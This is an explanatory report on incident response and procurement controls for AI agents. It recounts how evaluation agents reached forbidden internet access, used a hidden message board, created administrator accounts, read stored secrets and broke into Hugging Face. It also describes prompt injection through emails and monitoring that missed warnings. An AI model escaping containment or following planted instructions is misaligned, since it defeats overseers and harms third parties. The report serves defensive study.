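Hugging Face had trouble finding a model for the analysis, which required submitting real attack commands. Commercial model providers blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access. An organisation can avoid the delay by testing its analysis tools on this kind of material before an incident.

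Containment can also remove evidence. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, so the outside investigators couldn't run it. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators need to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. A vendor that can build a secure enough isolated laboratory could keep a copy of the model there, so that investigators could run it while it stayed contained. An operator using a hosted model can only ask the vendor to keep that version available.

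### Reversing actions and clearing memory

The company needs a list of everything the agent changed outside its own system. Suppose five of the nine toner orders have arrived and the company can still cancel the other four. Cancelling them saves EUR 19,200, and recovering the remaining EUR 24,000 depends on whether Alder accepts returns. Someone also has to correct the stock forecast, which may now treat nine deliveries in two weeks as normal.

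When one action depends on another, the company usually has to reverse the later one first. If the agent changed Alder's delivery terms and then placed an order under them, restoring the terms first could change an order that the company is trying to cancel. Some actions can't be reversed. The company can ask a supplier to delete an email containing a competitor's prices, but the supplier may already have read it.

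Corrupted memory is less visible. Suppose the agent read an email from Alder on 30 October and stored the note "Toner: order daily." Restoring the memory from 29 October removes the note, but also every useful note stored since then. If each entry records its source, the company can instead delete only the notes that came from that email and any later notes based on them. It should also check whether other agents have copied the note.

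The email may still be in the mailbox. If the agent reads it again once it is back in service, it may store the same note. Before restoring the agent's right to place orders, the company should give it the email in a sandbox and see what it does.

*AIR* (2026) proposes building incident response into the agent system, which would detect an incident, try to contain it and restore a safe state, and then write a rule to prevent a repeat. The paper tested this on coding agents, agents that operate computers and agents that control physical actions, with people judging whether each response had worked. It reports robust results for coding agents but excludes irreversible incidents from its measure of remediation. A rule written after one incident can also be too narrow. For example, a rule against ordering toner twice in one week would not prevent duplicate orders of printer paper.

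### The Hugging Face breach from detection to notice

OpenAI published two accounts of the breach on 26 August 2026. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue. |
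| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator access to an internal software service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
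| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert and begins stopping the evaluation. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement. |

On 27 June, the responders knew where the activity came from and that the agents were using a message board. They seem to have let it continue because they knew its source. But agents in an authorised evaluation can still do things that nobody authorised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as one of several occasions when OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings.

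The information also did not reach the people making decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage weren't aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the problem as a compromised software service, fixed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents used it to regain internet access less than 47 hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July. The repair had not addressed the agents' tendency to look for such a route.

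The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets. On the same day, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed those keys.

Containment continued for another ten days. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI shut down the last known version from the model family on 29 July. It is now working on tools to halt a type of evaluation across the company, and to end an evaluation automatically if the people paged don't respond.

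OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI used hindsight from this incident to improve its monitoring techniques, so a better test would be an incident that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

Attribution required information from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. If the companies had compared such details when they spoke on 17 July, they might have found the connection three days sooner.

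OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected the break-in to its agents, and it told the public the next day. The delay was in detection. Eight days passed between the start of the break-in and the alert that led OpenAI to its agents, and even that alert was about activity on OpenAI's own systems.

### The Medicare portal

Notice took much longer in a case involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

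| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's discovery | 44 to 74 days |
| From discovery to notice | 10 to 40 days |
| From access to notice | 84 days |

The ranges cover every possible discovery date in August. Better monitoring could have shortened the first interval but not the second, which began after OpenAI already knew. A company needs some time to check a finding before it alarms a government, yet the affected organisation may need to preserve its own logs before they expire. If it kept logs for only 30 days, the record of 18 June would have been gone before August. The company can first send a brief notice that gives the time and the affected system, and say that the cause and consequences are still unknown.

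### Finding the causes

Ezell and colleagues offer a method for working out why an agent acted as it did. They adapt it from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the crew's actions back to the organisation. Their framework has three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, contextual factors from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors from how it handled a particular case.

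They divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The terms describe visible flaws in behaviour and don't imply that the agent thinks like a person. An analysis of the toner orders might begin like this:

| Type of cause | Hypothesis | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | the prompt says never to let supplies run out | system prompt and its history |
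| Contextual | Alder's email recommends daily orders | the email as the agent received it |
| Cognitive: observation | the agent overlooked its earlier orders | the order history in its context |
| Cognitive: understanding | it read nine cartons a quarter as nine a day | reasoning traces and repeated tests |
| Cognitive: decision-making | it saw the large stock but chose to order anyway | stock data and the options it considered |
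| Cognitive: action | it meant to place one order but retried after false errors | tool responses and order requests |

Several rows can apply at once, and each needs a different repair. If a tool returned an error after every successful order, a better prompt wouldn't help much. Investigators can use the reasoning traces to decide which row to test first, but the traces can't establish the cause.

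Outsiders often lack the information to complete such a table. The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Public information showed that the software had failed to filter the email and its consequences, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instruction for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To determine that, the researchers would have needed activity logs, reasoning traces and documentation of the defences.

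The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a broader method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for accidents in which the parts of a system interact badly, including cases where no single part has broken. An investigator:

1. defines the loss and the system to study;
2. maps who or what controls each part, and what information comes back to them;
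3. asks of each controller why its decision seemed reasonable at the time;
4. looks for flaws in the system as a whole, such as poor communication or conflicting goals;
5. recommends changes and checks later whether they worked.

In a CAST analysis of the Hugging Face breach, the agents' exploitation of a software flaw would be only part of the explanation. Investigators would also examine why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, including what rule they had for stopping an evaluation, what they knew about the team's observations in May, and how much pressure they were under to keep evaluations running. For the restart on 7 July, investigators would examine what evidence the leaders required before giving permission.

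OpenAI's planned changes suggest that it found gaps of this kind. It intends to define which behaviour requires escalation, name the teams that must take part, and specify who can pause activity, notify others or approve a restart. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as of security. If only the security team or only the alignment team investigated, it could easily miss causes in the other's area.

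There is no public CAST analysis to compare with OpenAI's account. OpenAI is still reviewing its response process, and its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded that process and the effectiveness of its safeguards. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), IANS says its security advisers still have questions about which standards and governance the industry should adopt.

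Studying many incidents together can reveal patterns that a single case can't. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes both single-case and multi-case analysis but considers incident analysis in AI safety to be at an early stage. Public databases rely largely on news stories and voluntary reports, so they rarely include the logs needed to establish a cause. Similar stories about agents that "went rogue" could therefore describe different faults.

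### Who has to report an incident?

The EU's AI Act calls the vendor of an AI system its provider and the operator its deployer. One company can be both. If a company builds an agent on a vendor's model and uses it under its own name, the company may have the provider's duties for the agent while the vendor keeps those for the model.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom and how soon | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
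| AI Act, high-risk systems | vendor | national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of a serious incident | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | operator | the vendor immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | model vendor | the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
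| General Data Protection Regulation, personal data breach | organisation that decides how the data are used, often the operator | data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of learning of the breach | already in force |
| General Data Protection Regulation, personal data breach | supplier that processes data for that organisation, often the vendor | the organisation, without undue delay | already in force |

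An amendment that took effect in July 2026 set the two dates for high-risk systems. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that fall under EU product safety law. The vendor's deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A serious incident under the Act involves harm such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The toner orders caused no harm of that kind, and an ordinary purchasing agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so the company would have no duty to report them under the Act. If the agent had also emailed employees' home addresses to Alder, the company might have 72 hours to report a data breach, just as it might if a careless buyer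 had sent them.

The duty for general-purpose models is also limited. It covers only the most capable ones, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype, so it is unclear whether the duty covers it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was commercially available, but OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than the customers' version had.

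The required contents of an incident report are also less settled than the deadlines. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft EU code of practice asked model vendors for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but that the EU hadn't explained how to do that analysis. An operator and its vendor could therefore submit different explanations of the same incident, each based on only the records it holds.

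Most of these deadlines start when an organisation learns of an incident, so they do little about slow detection, but they can shorten the delay between detection and notice. The EU's 72-hour rule didn't govern the Australian case. If OpenAI had faced a similar deadline and discovered the incident as late as 31 August, it would still have had to give notice by 3 September, a week before the government received it.

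## What should a buyer require before an agent is bought or connected?

When a company buys an ordinary accounting program, its vendor review relies largely on a questionnaire about encryption, staff access, backups and past breaches. If the answers are satisfactory, the company usually doesn't ask again until the contract is up for renewal.

Suppose the company now wants an invoice agent, which compares suppliers' invoices with orders and prepares payments. The vendor didn't build all of it. One company supplies the model, another hosts it, and others provide the tools that read scanned documents or look up bank details. If the agent has eight such components, and each has a 10% chance of changing in any month, the chance that the questionnaire still describes the product after one month is:

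0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

After six months it is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. Most changes will be harmless, but a buyer can't tell which ones from an old questionnaire. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar problem with a hypothetical procurement agent. Its operator evaluated its permissions only at initial deployment, and other agents later came to rely on its output.

The buyer therefore needs some information before purchase and a right to more of it later. Each requirement supports a control inside the buyer's own organisation:

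| Stage | Requirement | Control that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | test results | choice of approval gates |
| Before purchase | list of components | approved tools and versions, response to new flaws |
| Before purchase | list of rights the agent needs | least privilege |
| Contract | access to logs | audit and investigation |
| Contract | notice of model changes | regression tests and rollback |
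| Contract | notice of incidents | containment |
| Contract | limits on data use | confidentiality and data protection |
| Contract | liability | spending limits and insurance |
| Contract | revocation and deletion at exit | removal of retired agents |
| After connection | periodic review | accurate registry and permissions |

### Test results, components and rights

The vendor should provide test results for the whole agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety-relevant behaviour depends on planning, tools, memory and policies as well as on the model. A good score for the model alone is therefore weak evidence that the invoice agent checks bank details.

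If the vendor reports that the agent handled 98% of 500 test invoices correctly, the buyer should ask what went wrong with the other ten, because payments to the wrong account would probably rule out the purchase, while misread reference numbers would only be a nuisance. The buyer also needs to know which version the vendor tested and where the invoices came from. A trial with the company's own invoices, including a few with altered bank details, would be more informative than the vendor's test. If the agent misses some of the altered ones, the company can have Paul Renner approve every payment to a new account, or decide not to buy.

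A buyer that wants a software bill of materials (SBOM) has to ask for one. An SBOM lists a program's components, with their suppliers and versions. When researchers find a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs for the products that contain it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners refer buyers of agents to two documents from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one on a shared vision for SBOMs and one on their minimum elements. They also list a paper on SBOMs for AI from the G7's cybersecurity working group.

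A list of software packages leaves out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. For the invoice agent, the list should also include the model and its version, the company that hosts it, the system prompt, and each tool and outside data source. A vendor that wants to keep its prompt secret can give customers a fingerprint of it instead.

The list can also reveal shared dependencies. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they studied rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If a company uses agents from four vendors, an outage at one model provider may therefore stop all four.

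Even a good list can become outdated while the agent is running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that tools and agents may load new packages dynamically, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. The company can use the list to decide which tools and versions to approve, but it needs a technical control to block the rest.

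The list of rights should give a reason for each operation. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and orders and create draft payments, but it doesn't need to release payments or change bank details. If the installation guide requires an administrator's account, the company can't apply least privilege without putting its own gateway in front of the agent. This is much easier to discover before the purchase than after the finance department starts using the product.

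The buyer should also ask whether the agent can have its own identity and how the agent can be stopped. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents they studied. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

### What vendors disclose

The AI Agent Index gives an idea of how much of this information a buyer can find without asking. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and selected 30 prominent, general-purpose agents: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each from public sources available by the end of 2025, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries.

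Of the 240 fields about safety, 135 (56%) had no public information. The share was highest for enterprise platforms (66%), the kind a company is most likely to buy for its finance department, followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%).

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
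| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation documented | 9 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| Agent-specific system card | 4 |

A system card is a document that describes a system's tests, risks and safeguards. The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also develop the underlying models.

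A vendor may have done testing even where a field is empty. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents themselves, and only four developers sent substantive comments. A vendor may also share results with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The sample excludes agents built for a single domain, so a specialised invoice agent wouldn't have qualified. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that the safety information is on the vendor's website.

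An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), similarly found ample information about agents' capabilities but limited information about safety. The two editions used different selection criteria, so comparing their figures wouldn't show whether disclosure had improved.

HubSpot Breeze, a case study in the later edition, is a platform on which businesses build agents from templates. Its agents require approval by default, but automatically triggered ones can run without it. HubSpot lists compliance certifications and says an outside firm did penetration testing, in which security testers try to break in, but it published neither the method nor the results. The platform also chooses the underlying OpenAI model automatically, which could make it harder for a customer to know when to repeat its own tests.

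Staufer and colleagues describe an agent that a customer builds on a vendor's platform as a joint product. The vendor can't anticipate how every customer will use the platform, and the customer can't inspect the model. If the company builds its invoice agent this way, the vendor's test report can't cover the instructions and permissions that the company adds.

### What a certificate attests

Vendors publish compliance certificates more often than safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents. Buyers will often see SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

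A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. The criteria cover security and, if the provider includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report examines whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also examines whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

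For the invoice agent, a Type 2 report could show that the vendor removed former employees' access and reviewed changes to its software. It normally wouldn't show how often the agent pays a false invoice or follows an instruction hidden in one. The report may also leave out the controls of a subcontractor, such as the model provider. It lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to have. The buyer has to read the report's description of the system to find out whether the agent is included.

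ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers matters such as responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A certificate means that an outside body found that the organisation's management system met the standard within a stated scope. A certified vendor should have a process for assessing the invoice agent's risks, but the buyer can't tell from the certificate what risks the vendor found or whether they are acceptable to the buyer.

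Both documents are worth requesting because a vendor with poor access controls endangers its customers, however well its agent performs. The documents can shorten the questionnaire, but the buyer still needs test results for the agent.

State audit laws may give buyers another source of evidence. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both deal with AI audits, but how much a buyer can rely on an audit depends on whom and what it covers. An audit of a model developer's safety procedures wouldn't cover an invoice agent that another company built on the model. The register of auditors that AB 1405 originally proposed would help a buyer choose an auditor but wouldn't provide evidence about any product. Before accepting such an audit in place of its own checks, the buyer should find out when the legal duty begins, whether it applies to this vendor, and whether customers can read the findings.

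### Contract terms and public purchasing rules

The US government has written some of these requirements into its own rules for buying AI. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, tells agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor and to restrict the use of nonpublic government data for training.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued a more detailed contract clause on 28 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause took effect on 19 October and applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The clause is a class deviation, an approved departure from GSA's normal acquisition regulation. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking,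 which has no date yet, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

GSA narrowed the clause considerably while drafting it. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts for AI capabilities and banned AI components made or controlled by foreign entities. In June, GSA replaced the ban with a preference for US systems, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. The final version applies only if a large language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, lists agentic systems among the covered products.

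The clause doesn't bind private buyers, but they can borrow from it. Its deadlines, which come from FedScoop and The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), are unusually specific:

| Event | Vendor's deadline for notice |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as replacing the model | 30 calendar days beforehand |
| Change that materially weakens guardrails, worsens performance or increases bias | 7 calendar days |
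| Model provider announces that it will retire a model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the vendor knows of it |
| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

**Model changes.** The contract should require the vendor to make each new version of the invoice agent available during the 30-day notice period, which gives the company enough time to run its regression tests. If the tests fail, the contract should let the company postpone the change or leave without a penalty. The clause's separate rules for emergency changes seem sensible, because a vendor shouldn't leave a serious security flaw open for a month. The company still needs prompt notice of these changes so that it can test them afterwards.

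A reporting deadline that starts when the vendor discovers an incident doesn't account for delays further up the supply chain. If the model provider takes 72 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor takes another 72 hours to tell the buyer, the buyer learns of the incident six days after the provider did. By then the agent may have prepared hundreds of payments. The buyer should ask how quickly each subcontractor must report to the vendor, and have the vendor send incident notices to someone who can stop the agent at any hour. The GSA clause also requires the vendor to preserve evidence for 90 days. Statutory reporting duties apply separately from these contractual ones.

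**Logs.** MeriTalk reports that the GSA clause requires a system that uses agentic steps to provide a summary of the steps it records. The agency gets this summary through the user interface, if there is one, and through a documented programming interface with an audit trail. The clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. A programming interface lets the company copy the records to its own log every day instead of requesting them after something goes wrong. The vendor still wrote those records, so the company should compare them with its own gateway and payment logs.

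The right to take logs away when the contract ends is less clear. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of data outputs. The clause's export rules cover government data, so they may not cover every log. A private buyer can avoid this uncertainty by naming the logs in the export terms and stating how long the vendor must keep them.

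**Data use.** The clause forbids vendors from using government data to train or improve models for other customers unless the contract authorises it. The invoice agent will have access to Brightwell's prices, which the company may have promised to keep confidential. A ban on training wouldn't stop the vendor's staff from reading invoices while handling a support request, so the contract also has to limit access to the data, its storage and which subcontractors receive it.

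**Liability.** Suppose the invoice agent costs EUR 40,000 a year and the vendor limits its liability to one year's fees. If the agent mistakenly pays a fraudster EUR 150,000, the company would lose at least EUR 110,000 even if the vendor were entirely at fault. The company can negotiate a higher limit or buy insurance to recover more of the loss. It can also cap the payments that go out without a person's approval, which might prevent the loss.

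The GSA clause also caps the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order if the government terminates the contract for cause, FedScoop reports. On a USD 400,000 order, the cap would be USD 100,000, so an agency that spent USD 160,000 removing the system would have to cover the remaining USD 60,000 from other sources.

**Exit.** The vendor must let the customer export government data in open or standard formats. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete that data, along with backups, caches, search indexes and any model weights it tuned for the customer, and document the deletion. The buying company must also revoke the agent's access and retire it in the registry. Otherwise the vendor may still have working credentials after it deletes the data. An agency or company that must retain certain records should export them before the deletion begins.

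A private contract should state that its negotiated terms take precedence over the vendor's conflicting standard terms, including those that users accept by clicking. Otherwise, an employee who clicks "I agree" during an update could accept weaker terms for the whole company. Wiley reports that the GSA clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service in the same way.

Subcontractors need matching duties. The Legal 500 warns that contractors remain responsible under the clause even when they don't control the underlying model. An agent vendor that promises 30 days' notice has to get the same commitment from its model provider, and a small vendor may lack the bargaining power to do so. The buyer can ask to see the relevant part of the provider's terms.

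The company may also have little bargaining power. If the vendor refuses to give notice of model changes, the company can detect some of them with nightly tests. If the vendor refuses access to logs, the company can record everything that passes through its own gateway. Neither is a full replacement, so the company should give the agent fewer rights than it would under better terms. If the vendor won't promise to report incidents or delete data, the company may have no adequate substitute and should probably choose another product.

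The GSA clause generally doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only in its own back office, but a private buyer might want to know about that use too. For example, an accounting firm that doesn't sell AI may still give the buyer's invoices to an agent. The buyer would learn of this only if its ordinary supplier contracts required the firm to disclose it.

### Review after connection

Once the invoice agent is connected, the company should review it at regular intervals, and also after any incident or important change, such as a replaced model, a new subcontractor or a sale of the vendor.

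The reviewer can start by comparing the permissions the agent has with those it uses. If the agent has twelve permissions and has used seven in the past 90 days, the other five are candidates for removal, although one may be needed only for closing the annual accounts. The reviewer should then compare the vendor's current list of components with the list from the time of purchase, and check that the agent's owner still works for the company.

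The review should also test the contract. The company can request the log of one past invoice and time how long the vendor takes to deliver it. It can also send a test message to the vendor's incident contact and check that its own people would receive the reply. A new SOC 2 report is worth reading for exceptions, which are controls the accountant found did not work, but it contains little about changes to the agent.

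An annual review is probably adequate for an agent that only searches public catalogues. A quarterly review, along with continuous monitoring, seems more reasonable for one that prepares payments.

### Agents that arrive without procurement

An employee can connect an agent to the company's data in less than a minute without buying anything. Suppose Ruth Doyle tries a free AI assistant that summarises meetings. She clicks "Connect" and sees a request from the company's login service to let the assistant read her calendar and email. When she agrees, the login service gives the assistant an OAuth access token, which lets it read them even when she isn't using the assistant. The service often also provides a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the assistant can use to get new access tokens.

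Doyle didn't share her password, and the login service worked as designed. But nobody reviewed the vendor or signed a contract, and the assistant isn't in the agent registry. The identity software company Okta gives similar examples, including coding agents connected to code repositories and note-taking tools connected to calendars. In Okta's survey, 91% of organisations were using AI agents, but only 10% of leaders reported a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities. Okta sells a product for managing them, and "well-developed" is a demanding standard, so the gap may look wider than it is.

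A company can also acquire an agent when a vendor adds one to software the company already uses. The purchasing department may have approved a customer database years before the vendor added an agent that sends emails. Contracts for ordinary software should therefore require vendors to give notice of new AI features, and administrators should keep those features off until someone has reviewed them.

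Okta describes a breach at a developer platform that it doesn't name. An employee had connected a corporate account to a third-party AI tool without the IT department's knowledge. Attackers compromised the tool and used the connection to reach internal systems, API keys and other secrets. This resembles the April 2026 breach at the web hosting company Vercel, which also began with a third-party AI tool. Okta calls the breach an identity failure based on its own understanding of events and offers no technical evidence, so its account is more useful as an example of how attackers can get in than as evidence about a particular company.

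The theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift in August 2025 shows that approved connections carry a similar risk. Drift is a website chat product with AI features, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. According to Google's threat researchers, attackers used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

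The attackers needed only the tokens and didn't have to manipulate the AI in Drift. Customers who had bought the product properly were exposed too, so a ban on unapproved tools wouldn't have protected them. Narrower permissions would have reduced the data the attackers could copy, and an alert for unusually large exports might have revealed the theft sooner. A customer with a list of its connections could have found and revoked Drift's access as soon as it heard the news.

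The company can configure its login service so that employees can't approve an outside tool's access to email, files or source code on their own. Each request then goes to an administrator, who checks the vendor and the requested scope, names an owner for the agent and adds it to the registry. For existing connections, the administrator can export the list of OAuth grants each month, review first those that can read or change the most data, and revoke any that nobody can explain.

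The approval process has to be reasonably quick. If a calendar tool needs the same three-month review as the invoice agent, Doyle may forward her work emails to a personal account and connect the assistant there, where the company can't see or revoke its access. A short review within a few days would be enough for a tool that reads only her calendar, and the full review could be reserved for tools that can read her mailbox or act in her name.

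## Where do extended controls fall short, and what would have to be added?

Specialists disagree about whether a company that extended all its existing controls to agents would be adequately protected. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who wrote the August post for NIST, expect the industry to build secure agent protocols on today's identity standards. Their best argument is that many of the weaknesses they describe are old. A new kind of control won't help a company that still stores permanent keys in a text file. The PocketOS deletion fits this argument, because ordinary limits on one token would have prevented it.

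*Securing the Future of IAM* (Li, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase applies the idea. Agents can join the same groups as employees and go through the same access checks and periodic reviews. An administrator can suspend one agent, one type of agent or all of them by changing a single status. The article is also recruitment material and gives no results, but using one system for people and agents does mean that a company has only one place to look when it needs to remove access.

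Critics reply that agents differ from the actors these controls were designed for. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* points out that a company hires its employees and installs its services, so somebody knows about both in advance. An agent may exist for only one task, anyone with access to a model's API can create one, and the model determines what the agent does. A reader's comment below NIST's post objects that a company may know every identity and validly authorise every step, yet lose track of whether the agent is still doing what its user intended.

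In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, lists five things that ordinary policy engines lack. Companies already have a partial answer to each, shown in the right-hand column.

| Gap, according to Tallam | Existing partial answer |
|---|---|
| The engine checks one request and not the whole plan | plans that a person approves in advance |
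| It recognises one principal and not a chain of delegation | nested actors in a token, though the receiving system may not base its decision on the earlier ones |
| It can't express "the parent agent's rights, minus ordering" | a narrower scope at each token exchange |
| It keeps no memory between requests | running totals, such as a limit on spending per supplier |
| It answers only yes or no | approval gates |

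The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tallam would keep existing policy languages for single requests and add the missing functions around them, and *Five Primitives* builds on existing standards for workload identity. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that the standards have to evolve. The main question is whether a company that used everything in the right-hand column would still be missing something important.

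### Reading a customer list, then sending an email

Permission checks that assess each action separately can miss harm caused by a combination of permitted actions. For example, a company's sales agent may be allowed to read the customer list to answer questions about accounts, and to email outside partners to help organise events. When Brightwell, a partner, asks who might attend a trade fair, the agent reads the list and emails all 3,000 customer names to Brightwell. The checks would allow both actions, whether the cause was a hidden instruction or an attempt to be helpful.

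Existing data-loss prevention software, which scans outgoing messages, would probably catch 3,000 names, but it is less likely to recognise a sentence that mentions the three largest customers. The company could take away one of the agent's two rights, but then the agent couldn't do one of its jobs.

Tallam proposes making permission depend on what has already happened in the session. A simple version gives every document a level: 0 for public, 1 for internal and 2 for confidential. The policy decision point keeps a level S for the session, which starts at 0. Each time the agent reads a document r, the level can rise but never fall:

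S ← max(S, level(r))

The agent may send a message to a recipient d only if

S ≤ clearance(d)

Outside companies have a clearance of 0. The morning then looks like this:

| Time | Action | S afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | read the trade fair's public programme | 0 | allow |
| 10:01 | email the programme to Brightwell | 0 | allow |
| 10:02 | read the customer list | 2 | allow |
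| 10:05 | email Brightwell | 2 | deny |

The same agent sends both emails to the same recipient with the same rights, and only the history differs. Access rules can take history into account. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash described a policy under which a consultant who has read one bank's files may not open those of a competing bank. The theory therefore already exists, but companies may need new ways to share records between systems to apply it to agents, because a company's mail system usually has no record of what the sender read in the customer database.

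The rule also blocks harmless messages. At 10:10 the agent can't tell Brightwell when the delivery van will arrive, although the van has nothing to do with the list. Tallam suggests six responses besides allowing or denying an action: pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's rights, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. The system could modify the 10:05 email, for example, by removing the names before sending it. Rollback doesn't help once Brightwell has read the email. It may be simplest to let the agent fetch only the accounts that a task concerns, so that it never holds the whole list.

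The rule has to cover every way data can leave the company. An agent that can't send an email might put the names in a calendar invitation or a shared file. Tallam would therefore attach an approval requirement to the ability to send data outside rather than to a list of named actions. Copies must also keep the sensitivity level of the original. If the agent saves the customer names in its memory today and reads the note tomorrow in a new session, S will start at 0 again unless the note has kept the list's level. The rule also doesn't protect a customer spreadsheet that nobody labelled.

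A design called CaMeL controls data flows within a single agent more finely. It works out the agent's steps from the user's trusted request, so that text in a retrieved email can't change them, and it restricts where each piece of data may go. Tallam reports that agents completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with email, banking and travel tasks, with CaMeL and 84% without it. Whether a company should accept this drop depends on how much harm a leak could do.

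Tallam's own evidence is much more limited. The tests cover only the core of the policy engine, which made each decision in under ten microseconds and never let a delegate exceed its delegated rights. They show that the software follows its rules, but Tallam leaves testing with working agents to later research. *Five Primitives* doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it describes a system that authorises one action at a time. The critics are right that per-action checks miss this kind of harm, but they haven't shown how much of it their remedy would prevent.

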